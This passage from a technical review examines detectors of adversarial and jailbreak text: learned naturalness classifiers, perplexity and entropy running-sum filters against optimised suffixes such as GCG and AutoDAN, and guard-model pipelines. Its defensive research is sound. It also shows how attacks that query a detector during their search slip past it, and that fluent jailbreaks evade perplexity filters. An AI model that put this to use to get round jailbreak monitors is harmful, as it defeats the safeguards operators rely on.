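The optimisers used to generate the training examples determine q. If half the optimised examples come from GCG and half from AdvPrompter, q is an even mixture of the two, and the trained score estimates how natural text compares with that mixture. A third optimiser may produce text that is improbable under both p and q, and the score for such text is arbitrary. Even with a single optimiser, q changes with the target model, the length of the search and the starting string. Alon and Kamfonas used GCG's default settings and cautioned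 that the perplexities could shift with a longer search.

Developers must also decide whether to include failed attacks. Alon and Kamfonas labelled prompts by intention, so an unsuccessful attack still counted as an attack, because they considered it worth detecting a malicious user early. The exception was prompts that still ended in the 20 exclamation marks, which they treated as harmless. A classifier trained only on the suffixes that worked would learn from a smaller and possibly quite different set of texts.

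Labels can apply to the whole text or to each token. Whole-text labels work for any optimiser, but they do not mark which part of a prompt is suspicious, so the classifier can learn from the request instead. Token labels are easy to produce for suffix attacks, because the program that attaches the suffix can record where it begins. A classifier trained on them lets an operator see or remove the suspicious part. Token labels make less sense when an optimiser rewrites an entire prompt, because there is no boundary to mark.

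### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that separates the training classes for reasons unrelated to the intended distinction. A classifier that uses one may still have estimated the density ratio correctly for the two collections of training files, but those collections differ from each other in ways that the two classes do not in real traffic.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, found a formatting flaw in benchmarks for detecting machine-written scientific abstracts. The human abstracts had kept the line breaks of their source files, while the machine-written ones were mostly unbroken blocks. In one benchmark, checking for a double space classified 99% of the abstracts correctly. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, reached an F1 of at least 0.995 on three benchmarks with this flaw. On four benchmarks without it, the same models'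 F1 fell to 0.333, the score a classifier gets on balanced classes by giving every text the same label.

Public detectors trained on other data also relied on the same cue. Voznyuk and Grabovoy re-wrapped the lines of machine-written abstracts without changing a word. For one widely used detector, this reversed between 42% and 58% of its correct decisions, after subtracting the effect of a control edit. Document length was a strong cue in only two of the ten collections they examined.

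The problem is easy to fix in this case. Standardising line breaks, spaces, quotation marks and dashes before training raised the average F1 on the four clean benchmarks from 0.333 to 0.652. Scores on the original benchmarks fell, as they should when a model can no longer use an illegitimate cue. Some models avoid the problem by accident. DeBERTa's tokeniser discards line breaks, so the model scored only 0.69 to 0.77 on the flawed benchmarks and looked like a much worse detector than RoBERTa.

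Other shortcuts are harder to remove. Fomin's classifier had an AUROC of 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, with training and test prompts from the same datasets. When he left out each dataset in turn and tested on it, the AUROC was 0.912. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time, and most of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so the source usually revealed the label. Leaving out mixed datasets also lowered accuracy, from 94.5% to 69.1% for one that was half malicious.

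Fomin then identified 14 internal features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets and deleted them. The AUROC changed by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features compensated. He also tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples, and the best gained 0.7 points. His analysis suggests that the signals identifying a dataset partly overlap with those identifying an attack, in which case nobody can simply subtract one from the other.

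It is not always clear what should count as a shortcut. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found detectors relying on HTML attributes and software-licence boilerplate, which are cues about where a text came from. But it argues that there is a good case for using a formatting quirk that appears consistently in AI-written text across many contexts. The test is whether the cue will still be present in the texts the detector has to judge. Damani and colleagues warn that a discriminator given raw text may rely on verbosity, word choice or formatting, so they extract the features they care about and give the discriminator only those.

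Among the cues in optimised text, high perplexity raises this question most sharply. GCG's output does have high perplexity, but a classifier trained only on GCG might learn nothing else and then miss every fluent attack. Besides their perplexity-matched test, Alshaalan and Rodrigues ran a harder version with ordinary prompts chosen to have higher perplexities than the attacks, so that a detector relying on perplexity would tend to flag the wrong ones.

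## What happens when a learned naturalness score is imposed on an attack?

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test in the 2022 paper that listed the usual rules for comparing a text with its original. They trained a classifier to recognise the output of published attacks, then reran three of those attacks with the extra requirement that the classifier accept the result. The attacks succeeded far less often, and Wang and colleagues concluded that language models are more robust than earlier papers had claimed.

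The attacks targeted classifiers built on BERT and related models, which labelled film reviews as positive or negative or judged whether one sentence followed from another. These classifiers are small and old by the standards of 2026, and none of the attacks resembles a suffix search on a chatbot, so the success rates are mostly of historical interest. The experiment's design matters more, since few researchers seem to have repeated it.

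### The Degree of Anomaly

The training examples came from four attacks. DeepWordBug makes typos by changing, adding, deleting or swapping characters. TextFooler finds the words that most influence the target classifier and replaces them with synonyms. BertAttack picks words in a similar way but uses BERT to propose replacements that fit the context. SCPN paraphrases the whole sentence using a different grammatical structure.

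Wang and colleagues ran these attacks on four datasets. MR and SST2 contain excerpts from film reviews, averaging 20 words, while IMDB contains whole reviews, averaging 215. MNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the attacks altered only the second. The detector was another copy of BERT, fine-tuned with cross-entropy loss on the original texts and their altered versions.

The Degree of Anomaly is the detector's predicted probability that a text is adversarial. High values therefore indicate adversarial text, the reverse of the score D, and an ideal detector trained on equal numbers of natural and adversarial texts would give q/(p + q). A limit of 0.5 would then admit exactly the texts that are more probable in the natural sample than in the attacks' output.

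Wang and colleagues first trained a separate detector for each attack on each dataset, then a general one on everything together. The general detector usually did better. On MR, its F1 was 0.880 against TextFooler and 0.835 against BertAttack, compared with 0.846 and 0.815 for the separate detectors. They infer that different attacks leave common traces. But the general detector had far more training data, which might explain much of the gain. In their tests, accuracy against TextFooler kept rising markedly until the detector had about 4,000 altered examples. DeepWordBug's typos were much easier to learn, and 100 examples were enough for 95% accuracy.

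### Sentences that the fixed rules allowed

Wang and colleagues give two altered sentences that satisfied three fixed rules but failed the learned one. The fixed rules required a sentence similarity above 40%, changes to fewer than 20% of the words, and no new grammar errors.

| Original wording | Altered wording | Similarity | Words changed | New grammar errors | Degree of Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
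| "So aggressively cheery that…" | "Thereby powerfully cheery that…" | 86.6% | 18.2% | 0 | 92.9% |
| "couldn't have done any better" | "couldn't have done any best" | 85.2% | 4.8% | 0 | 97.6% |

The second alteration is plainly ungrammatical, but the grammar checker missed it. Such misses are common. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that LanguageTool flagged errors in 17.7% of altered reviews, while people who compared them with the originals reported new errors in 40.6%.

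Still, the comparison makes the learned score look better than it is, because a 40% similarity requirement is very loose. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* used human judgments to set the minimum at 98%, which both sentences would probably have failed.

*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a learned discriminator can add something to strict rules. It tested a detector on several attacks, including the version of TextFooler with those stricter limits. The detector uses the discriminator from ELECTRA, a language model whose pretraining included spotting words that another model had replaced. It masks the five most suspicious tokens and measures how much the target classifier's confidence changes. A large change suggests that the original prediction depended on planted words.

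Across three datasets, the discriminator's AUROC against the stricter TextFooler was between 0.965 and 0.989, compared with 0.63 to 0.69 for GPT-2 perplexity. The discriminator needed no examples of attacks because its pretraining replaces words at random, which resembles what a word-swapping attack does. But the final score also depends on the target model's response, so it measures fragility as well as odd wording. Zhu and colleagues used the score only to filter finished texts, so their results do not show how well an attack's search would work with the score as a constraint.

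### Success rates under the limit

Wang and colleagues kept each attack's existing rules and also required the Degree of Anomaly to stay below 0.5. They left out SCPN because its success rate was already very low. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against BERT without and with the limit.

| Dataset | TextFooler | BertAttack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 80.4 → 39.8 | 84.7 → 15.4 | 82.3 → 8.9 |
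| SST2 | 60.9 → 35.9 | 87.3 → 11.7 | 78.6 → 2.3 |
| IMDB | 86.6 → 41.9 | 87.4 → 18.2 | 74.5 → 28.6 |
| MNLI | 86.5 → 45.4 | 89.8 → 20.5 | 76.8 → 33.5 |

The results were similar on MR with RoBERTa or ELECTRA as the target. TextFooler's success rate fell from 67.2% to 36.9% against RoBERTa and from 63.6% to 34.6% against ELECTRA.

TextFooler performed best under the limit on every dataset, although the detector had caught more of its ordinary output than BertAttack's on MR and SST2. An attack's usual detection rate is evidently a poor predictor of how well it will perform when the detector becomes part of the search.

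A filter and a constraint can use the same classifier and threshold but give very different results. A filter discards texts after the attack has finished, while a constraint rejects candidates during the search, so the attack can try others. Wang and colleagues report that, without the constraint, TextFooler succeeded on 80.4% of MR texts and the detector caught 81.8% of its output. If the detector caught successful attacks at that rate, filtering them afterwards would have left a success rate of about 15%. With the constraint, the success rate was 39.8%.

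| Attack and dataset | No limit | Filtered afterwards (estimate) | Limit during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, MR | 80.4% | 15% | 39.8% |
| TextFooler, MNLI | 86.5% | 10% | 45.4% |
| DeepWordBug, MNLI | 76.8% | 2% | 33.5% |
| BertAttack, MR | 84.7% | 21% | 15.4% |

The constrained search did better than the filtered one in ten of the twelve combinations of attack and dataset. An operator who tested the detector only on finished attacks would therefore have badly overestimated its protection against even a simple search that could query it.

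BertAttack on MR and SST2 showed the opposite result, possibly because these attacks change one word at a time. Turning "an apple" into "a pear" requires passing through "a apple" or "an pear", and a limit applied at every step would block both routes even though the final phrase is fine. A filter applied only to the final text would accept it.

### Hard limits and weighted penalties

The requirement that a score stay below 0.5 is a hard constraint. The search may not return a text that breaks it, however well the text fools the target. The alternative is to add the score to the quantity that the search minimises. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* gives the general form:

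total loss = (1 − λ) × attack loss + λ × evasion loss

The attack loss is low when the text has the desired effect on the target, and the evasion loss is low when the detector accepts it. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets their relative importance. Suppose a search has three candidates and uses the anomaly score as the evasion loss.

| Candidate | Attack loss | Anomaly score | Total at λ = 0.2 | Total at λ = 0.7 |
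|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.34 |

A hard limit of 0.5 rules out A, so the search selects B, the more effective of the remaining two. With a penalty, the search selects A at the lower weight and C at the higher one, but does not select B at either.

With a hard limit, every reported success meets the same standard, which is an advantage when measuring robustness. With a penalty, an attack can still succeed with text the detector rates as suspicious if that text is effective enough, so a success rate means little without the scores of the successful texts. The penalty does help the search, because it can favour candidates that are becoming less suspicious even before they would pass a hard limit.

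That advantage would have been small with this detector. In a sample of 1,000 texts, half of them adversarial, Wang and colleagues found that almost all the scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9. They therefore chose 0.5 as the threshold, but 0.3 or 0.7 would have classified nearly all the texts the same way. However, if a revision lowers the score from 0.999 to 0.99, the odds that the text is adversarial fall from 999:1 to 99:1, while a penalty on the probability falls by only 0.009. A search could instead use the logarithm of the odds, which falls from 6.9 to 4.6.

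The polarised scores also make "Degree of Anomaly" a slightly misleading name. The score reflects the detector's confidence that someone altered the text, and gives little indication of how strange the text is. The "Any best" example, a long sentence with one wrong word, scored higher than "Thereby powerfully cheery".

### Attacks left out of training

Wang and colleagues also tested the general detector on three attacks that were not used in its training: TextBugger, which alters characters; Alzantot, the genetic word-swapping search also known as GeneticAttack; and GAN, which uses a generative adversarial network to produce altered sentences. The table gives the detector's accuracy on test sets that were half original and half altered. There are no IMDB results for GAN.

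| Left-out attack | MR | SST2 | IMDB | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 96.0% | 95.6% | 93.2% | 89.1% |
| Alzantot | 87.8% | 86.5% | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| GAN | 89.9% | 89.2% | – | 85.4% |

These figures are close to those for the training attacks, but two of the left-out attacks closely resemble training attacks. TextBugger makes typos, as DeepWordBug does, and Alzantot swaps in synonyms, as TextFooler does. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks working at the same level produce similar texts. GAN is a somewhat better test because its output need not resemble SCPN's paraphrases. Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, ran a narrower test of this kind, training on one word-swapping attack and testing on others.

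Accuracy also doesn't separate missed attacks from false positives. On IMDB, the detector caught only 70.9% of Alzantot's texts, but its accuracy stayed above 80% because it rarely flagged an original. On MNLI, its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 13% of the original sentences. Those sentences came from the same dataset as its natural training examples, so the false positive rate could well be higher on unfamiliar kinds of writing. A constraint that rejects this many genuine sentences is stricter than a requirement that text be natural.

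### Are the models sturdier than reported?

It is fairly clear that many of the reported successes depended on bad text. *DA³* (2023) reached a similar view by comparing BertAttack's output with the originals. On one dataset, the target model's confidence in its answer was below 0.6 for most of the altered texts, which clearly separated them from the originals. Some of this low confidence is inevitable, because an attack that stops as soon as the answer changes often stops just past the point of change. The strict fixed rules in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* had an even larger effect than the learned limit, reducing TextFooler's success rate on MR from 86.6% to 10.6%.

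The further claim that the models are robust is much weaker. All three attacks in the constrained test had supplied training examples for the detector. The limit therefore steered each attack away from text resembling its own usual output, so a large drop was almost guaranteed. A fairer test would have applied the limit to TextBugger, Alzantot and GAN, which were not in the training set, but no such runs are reported.

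The attacks were also not designed to work under such a limit. They chose words as before but had to search a smaller space. A better search could find adversarial texts that they missed, so their success rates are a lower bound on what is possible. Even so, TextFooler succeeded more than a third of the time on every dataset, so the classifier remained vulnerable.

Wang and colleagues did not collect human ratings of the texts that passed or failed the learned limit, so it is also uncertain whether the limit tracks what people would call natural. Dyrmishi and colleagues provide a rough comparison. Their participants suspected a computer's involvement in 61.5% of TextFooler's reviews, 63.9% of BertAttack's and 21.4% of the originals. On MR, the detector caught 81.8% of TextFooler's texts and 75.3% of BertAttack's, while flagging only about 5% of originals. It evidently responded to differences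 that many readers do not notice. That is desirable in a filter, but a constraint built on the detector will exclude some texts that readers would accept as human.

Wang and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that the undetected texts were more natural. They plotted the detector's internal representation of each text, and the undetected ones lay close to the originals. But the detector classifies texts using that same representation, so texts it classes as normal should lie near normal texts whether or not they read well.

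The results for DeepWordBug depend heavily on how naturalness is defined. Its success rate on SST2 fell from 78.6% to 2.3%, probably largely because the detector had learned to reject typos. Calling a misspelling unnatural does not make the classifier more robust. People often make typos, and if one such as "blsend" can reverse the classifier's label for a review, users will sometimes trigger that failure by accident.

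People can also write adversarial texts deliberately. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) asked participants to change words in a text so that a classifier would get it wrong, while preserving its sentiment and keeping it natural. Participants fooled the classifier in 49% of attempts. When other people judged the results, the sentiment matched the original in only 58% of the texts that fooled the classifier, compared with 90% of those that did not. Roughly 28% of all attempts therefore fooled the classifier without changing the sentiment, so adversarial texts of reasonable quality do not seem to be rare.

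Changes in meaning, however, work in favour of Wang and colleagues. The Degree of Anomaly depends only on the altered text, so a fluent sentence that reverses the original verdict can pass. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people correctly labelled 88.8% of the originals, 85.9% of TextFooler's texts and 71.1% of BertAttack's. Some of the "successes" that survived the limit were probably texts whose sentiment had changed, which the classifier was right to label differently.

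Separating the classifier from the system around it resolves much of the disagreement. Limiting the attack's search leaves the classifier as fragile as before, but a system that checks each input with the detector may be harder to attack. Wang and colleagues built such a system. When their detector flags a text, the system replaces a quarter of the text's words with random synonyms before classifying it. This is meant to disrupt adversarial texts, which depend on a precise choice of words, while usually leaving the classification of ordinary texts unchanged. On MR, accuracy under attack from TextFooler rose from 16.9% to 66.2%, and accuracy on ordinary texts was essentially unchanged. The defence also raised accuracy under the left-out attacks, from 22.3% to 68.4% in the case of Alzantot.

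The detector's contribution to this defence was mainly to protect ordinary text. On SST2, accuracy under TextFooler was 77.2% when the system replaced words in every input and 72.3% when it replaced them only in flagged inputs. But replacing words only in flagged inputs raised accuracy on ordinary texts from 91.8% to 92.4%. Wang and colleagues also tried attacks that averaged the target's answers over five random versions of each candidate, which lowered accuracy on MR from 66.2% to 60.1%. Those attacks were adapted to the random substitutions but did not specifically try to evade the detector. This gap was common at the time, and *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021) notes that earlier text detectors had faced only attackers who did not know about them.

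### The missing second round

Wang and colleagues kept the detector frozen throughout the constrained attacks. They suggested repeatedly adding the texts that evaded it to its training set and rerunning the attacks, but left this for future work.

Retraining would probably block many of the survivors. But every survivor would enter the training set labelled as adversarial, including any that people would find natural. After enough rounds, the detector might reject good English because a search had produced it, and the attack's falling success rate would look like growing robustness. Human ratings at each round would help show whether this was happening. Earlier, *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (2020) trained a generator of adversarial text against a discriminator that learned alongside it.

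Later work has mostly borrowed parts of the idea. The most similar paper is *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024), which trains a model to paraphrase texts so that a classifier gets them wrong. A paraphrase counts only if one model assigns at least a 50% probability that it is linguistically acceptable and another assigns less than a 20% probability that it contradicts the original. The second test covers the changes of meaning that the Degree of Anomaly cannot detect. Neither model needs training on a particular attack's output, which avoids the circularity in the 2022 experiment. However, an acceptability model may overlook traces that a detector trained on attacks would catch.

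*Adversarial Decoding* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2024) also uses a naturalness score inside a search, but gets the score by prompting an existing language model about whether the text is readable, without training a classifier.

Searches published in 2026 still use fixed measures. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) guides its word substitutions with GloVe, a set of word vectors from well before BERT. *PromptEvolver* (2026), which searches for prompts that reproduce a given image, avoids gibberish by evolving whole prompts in ordinary language. It measures their naturalness only afterwards, by their average negative log-probability under a language model. The evolved prompts score about 2.8 to 2.9 (a perplexity of about 17), compared with 4.0 to 7.1 for earlier methods (a perplexity of about 55 to 1,200).

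## Can a better hand-written statistic match a trained classifier?

A windowed perplexity limit is a fairly weak baseline for a trained classifier. Alshaalan and Rodrigues propose a stronger baseline, a detector with no trained parts. It uses only the probabilities that a chat model already computes while processing a prompt, and it flags prompts in which the model's uncertainty rises and stays high. In their tests, the detector usually beat the best windowed perplexity rule, and in a limited comparison it also beat a trained detector.

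### A running sum of uncertainty

The detector measures entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. At position t, the entropy is

H_t = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p(v) is the probability that the model gives v after processing the earlier tokens. If the model is certain of the next token, the entropy is 0. If it considers ten tokens equally likely, the entropy is log 10, or 2.3. Perplexity depends on which token actually came next, while entropy depends only on what the model expected beforehand.

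Chatbot operators normally put a fixed set of instructions, the system prompt, before the user's message. The detector uses the median entropy over the system prompt as its baseline. It measures the normal spread with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of those entropies from the baseline, and multiplies this by 1.4826 to match the standard deviation of a bell curve. A few strange tokens in the system prompt have little effect on either median.

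Each token of the user's message then gets a score Z_t, its entropy minus the baseline, divided by the spread. The detector keeps a running sum of these scores that can never fall below zero:

W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + Z_t − k)

The sum starts at zero, and the detector raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold h. The slack k is a constant subtracted at every token, and the main tests set it to 0. This is a CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to detect lasting changes in a stream of measurements.

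Suppose the baseline is 2.0, the spread is 0.5 and the threshold is 4. The table follows a message of five tokens.

| Token | Entropy | Z | Running sum W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3 | 5 |

Tokens 2 and 4 have the same entropy, so a rule based on single tokens would treat them alike. The running sum returns to zero after token 2, because the next token is very predictable, but keeps growing after token 4 and triggers the alarm at token 5. The detector estimates that the suffix began just after the last zero, at token 4. With a slack of 1, the sum would reach only 3 and would not trigger the alarm.

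Real thresholds are much higher. On their conference poster, Alshaalan and Rodrigues use a threshold of 43.9 for LLaMA-2-7B, the smallest of Meta's LLaMA 2 chat models. A 20-token suffix would have to average 2.2 units per token above the baseline to reach that by itself.

### Matching the two classes on perplexity

The benchmark has 1,012 attacks: 200 each from GCG, AutoDAN and AutoDAN-HGA, 312 from AdvPrompter and 100 from BEAST. Each is a harmful request followed by an optimised suffix. The benchmark also has 1,012 benign prompts, half from TyDiQA, a collection of questions in many languages, and half from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions.

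Alshaalan and Rodrigues sorted the perplexities of the AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST prompts into 70 bins and drew benign prompts to match the number in each bin. They repeated this for six open-weight models, using the same attacks each time, so the six sets of results are not independent. Plain perplexity had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51, which only confirms that the matching worked.

The thresholds came from five-fold cross-validation, in which each round used four fifths of the prompts to set the threshold and the other fifth to test it. Alshaalan and Rodrigues describe their detector as "training-free", meaning that it learns no weights, but it still needs labelled attacks, or at least a sample of benign prompts, to set a single threshold.

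| Model | Windowed perplexity, F1 | Running sum, F1 | Windowed perplexity, AUROC | Running sum, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The windowed figures are for the best of five window lengths on each model. A detector that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 0.67 on this benchmark, so only scores above that are useful. The running sum's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.11 across folds, and its lead was larger than that only on the two LLaMA models.

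Of the prompts that triggered an alarm on LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% were attacks in which the alarm fell inside the suffix, and the other 20.4% were benign. Combined with the F1 of 0.82, this implies that the detector caught about 84% of the attacks and flagged about 22% of the benign prompts. The benign prompts are deliberately difficult, so the false-positive rate on everyday traffic may well be lower, but few operators could block prompts based on these alarms.

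The running sum worked better than windows in the harder test mentioned earlier, where the benign prompts had about three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks. At the thresholds with the best F1, a 15-token window flagged 99% of the benign prompts, while the running sum flagged 18% and still caught 84% of the attacks. Alshaalan and Rodrigues excluded Swahili and Finnish from this test because the models' tokenisers handle them badly, so the test omits two languages in which a real filter might struggle.

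### Accumulation matters more than entropy

The detector uses entropy instead of surprise (a token's negative log-probability), and it accumulates scores instead of averaging them in windows as windowed perplexity does. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested all four combinations of these choices on LLaMA-2-7B, with one-token windows.

| Method | Surprise, F1 | Entropy, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest single token | 0.73 | 0.70 |
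| Running sum | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Accumulation added 12 to 14 points for both entropy and surprise. Entropy performed worse than surprise with or without accumulation, but they kept it because, in their view, the system prompt provides a baseline for entropy and not for surprise. An operator who cared only about detection would choose surprise, at least for this model. The old filters apparently measured a useful quantity but combined its values badly.

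Part of the gain may come from length. Two prompts with the same average surprise can have different running sums because one has its surprising tokens bunched together or because one is longer. Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched the classes on perplexity but not on length. With no slack, a natural prompt that averages only 0.2 units above the baseline will reach a threshold of 43.9 after about 220 tokens.

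The results for other slack values are consistent with this worry. A slack of −0.5 adds half a unit at every token, so even normal text accumulates a higher score as it gets longer. This setting lies outside the standard CUSUM test, yet it raised F1 on all six models, to between 0.81 and 0.86. A slack of 0.5 lowered F1, and on both Vicuna models the running sum then did worse than the best window. A more benign explanation is that system prompts may have higher entropy than ordinary user text, in which case a negative slack corrects a baseline that is too high. A comparison with a detector that uses only length would have helped.

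Length also helps explain why the detector never raised an alarm before the suffix began. The harmful requests are short, and the sum will rarely reach the alarm threshold of about 44 within one sentence. The windowed rules often raised alarms too early, partly because a window can straddle the boundary between request and suffix.

### Optimisers left out of the tuning

Alshaalan and Rodrigues also set the threshold with one optimiser's attacks left out, then tested on those attacks and the benign prompts, using pools of three, four and five optimisers. With a slack of −0.5, the running sum's average AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.90, but its average F1 was only 0.49 to 0.53, compared with 0.47 to 0.51 for windowed perplexity. At the standard slack of 0, the running sum's F1 fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly below that of windowed perplexity. The comparison favours windowed perplexity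 because they picked its best window separately for each test.

Most of the fall in F1 comes from class imbalance, because a single optimiser contributes only 100 to 312 attacks against the same 1,012 benign prompts. With the error rates implied above, the F1 of 0.82 on equal classes would drop to 0.57 with 200 attacks and 0.41 with 100. The average over the five optimisers would be about 0.56. The rest of the fall suggests that a threshold tuned on some optimisers does not suit all the others.

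The high AUROC is weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems. The detector uses the attacks only to set its threshold, which does not affect AUROC, so leaving out an optimiser cannot change the AUROC on that optimiser's attacks. The AUROC does show that the score separates each optimiser's attacks from natural text fairly well, but windowed perplexity did about equally well.

### A comparison with a trained detector

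*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trained classifier in this comparison, Single Pass Detection (SPD). SPD records the negative log-probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions in the protected model's response to a prompt. A support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, then uses these 250 numbers to label the prompt as an attack or benign. Like a discriminator, SPD learns from labelled attacks, but it uses the response's token probabilities rather than the prompt's wording.

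On Llama 2, SPD caught 99.8% of GCG attacks and all AutoDAN-HGA attacks, while flagging at most 0.25% of ordinary prompts. A plain perplexity filter caught 98.6% of the GCG attacks and none of the AutoDAN-HGA attacks. When trained on just one successful attack of each kind, SPD still caught 96.6% of attacks and flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts. It did worse on Vicuna, where it caught 93.7% of attacks and flagged about 12% of ordinary prompts even with full training.

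Alshaalan and Rodrigues compared the running sum with SPD on two datasets. On an earlier pool of prompts for LLaMA-2-7B, the running sum had an F1 of 0.82 and SPD had 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for each. On attack data released with SPD, the running sum scored 0.98 and SPD scored 0.90. They call this a supporting comparison because the first pool was sampled differently from the main benchmark, and they leave a full test on all six models to future work.

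The second result needs particular caution. Candogan and colleagues report an F1 of 0.99 for SPD on Llama 2, so the 0.90 for the released version probably reflects some difference in set-up. The running sum's threshold was also tuned on half of the same data. The ordinary prompts in SPD's experiments include many short questions, such as "What was the eventual final goal of the Apollo projects?", while the AutoDAN-HGA attacks are too long to fit into RoBERTa's input. If the released data have the same pattern, a score that tends to grow with length can easily separate attacks from ordinary prompts.

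SPD's weakness is that it depends on its training examples. On Vicuna, a version trained only on GCG caught 98% of GCG attacks but none from AutoDAN-HGA, while a version trained only on AutoDAN-HGA caught 98.5% of those attacks but none from GCG. SPD also flagged 67.6% of programming tasks until 200 of them were added to its training set, which cut the rate to 8.6%. Retraining takes only seconds, but somebody first has to notice the problem and collect the examples.

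Candogan and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on the text of the same Vicuna prompts, which is closer to the discriminators described so far. It caught 97.3% of the GCG attacks and flagged at most 3.75% of ordinary prompts, but it missed every AutoDAN-HGA attack, even though its training set included 200 of them. They attribute this to RoBERTa's input limit, which cut off part of each attack. If they are right, the failure is weak evidence against learned detection in general, and splitting the prompts into sections might fix it, though a running sum wouldn't need this because it has no input limit.

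### Using the statistic as a first stage

A detector that flags a fifth of difficult benign prompts can still save money by choosing which prompts to send to a more expensive check. Alshaalan and Rodrigues ran their detector before LLaMA Guard on the stream of 17,297 prompts mentioned earlier, 4% of which were attacks. The system blocked a prompt only if the running sum passed its threshold and LLaMA Guard then classified the prompt as unsafe.

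| System | Guard calls saved | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1 alone | 0% | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| with windowed perplexity first | 18.2% | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| with running sum first | 42.2% | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA Guard 2 alone | 0% | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| with windowed perplexity first | 13.5% | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| with running sum first | 33.8% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

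LLaMA Guard 1 took 0.55 seconds per prompt on an NVIDIA H100, so skipping 7,301 calls would have saved about 67 of 159 minutes. These savings come from the threshold that skipped the most calls while keeping F1 at its best value, rounded to two decimal places. At the threshold with the highest unrounded F1, the savings were 22.3% and 16.7%, the range that Alshaalan and Rodrigues quote in their plain-language summary.

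F1 can stay the same while more attacks are missed. With the first version of LLaMA Guard, recall fell from 0.85 to 0.82, or about 22 more missed attacks out of 724, but fewer false alarms kept F1 unchanged. In a system of this kind, the second stage cannot catch anything that the first stage lets through.

Every attack in the test stream had an optimised suffix, so the test did not measure the larger risk, which is harmful requests without one. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observe that these requests have much the same entropy as the system prompt. Many of them would therefore never reach LLaMA Guard, which was built to catch them.

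Perplexity filters have a comparable gap. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports that a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records of fluent jailbreak attempts at any of five thresholds, although 346 of the attempts succeeded. An operator could reduce the risk by sending a random share of the unflagged prompts to the guard, or by using the statistic only to add checks, not to remove them.

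### Trained filters beside perplexity

A trained filter is not necessarily better than a hand-written one. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tested a trained gibberish scanner from the LLM-Guard toolkit and a perplexity filter. Their optimiser, adapted from AutoDAN-HGA, searched for readable phrases that make a model state less confidence in its answers. Most prompts containing these phrases passed both filters in most settings. The scanner's result is unsurprising, since it was trained to recognise gibberish and the phrases were readable. Obadinma and Zhu also put the phrases in the system prompt, where they would become part of the running sum's baseline.

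*Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) tested prompts that cause a model to generate far too much text. One version of the attack used random-looking prompts, and the other used a diffusion language model to make the prompts more natural. A hand-written perplexity filter, set to flag 1% of 735 real user prompts, caught all of the random-looking prompts and about two thirds of the more natural ones. Llama Guard 3 flagged few of either kind because their content is harmless. A trained detector of planted instructions flagged the random-looking prompts about three times as often as the more natural ones. Neither trained model was designed for this attack, and the perplexity filter required no knowledge of the attack's purpose.

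### What training adds and what it costs

Training a classifier can help when the attacks are known and examples are plentiful. In *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) split each prompt into sentence-like segments and used BERT to identify those belonging to a suffix. Their system deletes those segments and passes the rest to the chat model, which must then refuse the bare request itself. They report that this reduced the success rate of leading suffix attacks to below 4%.

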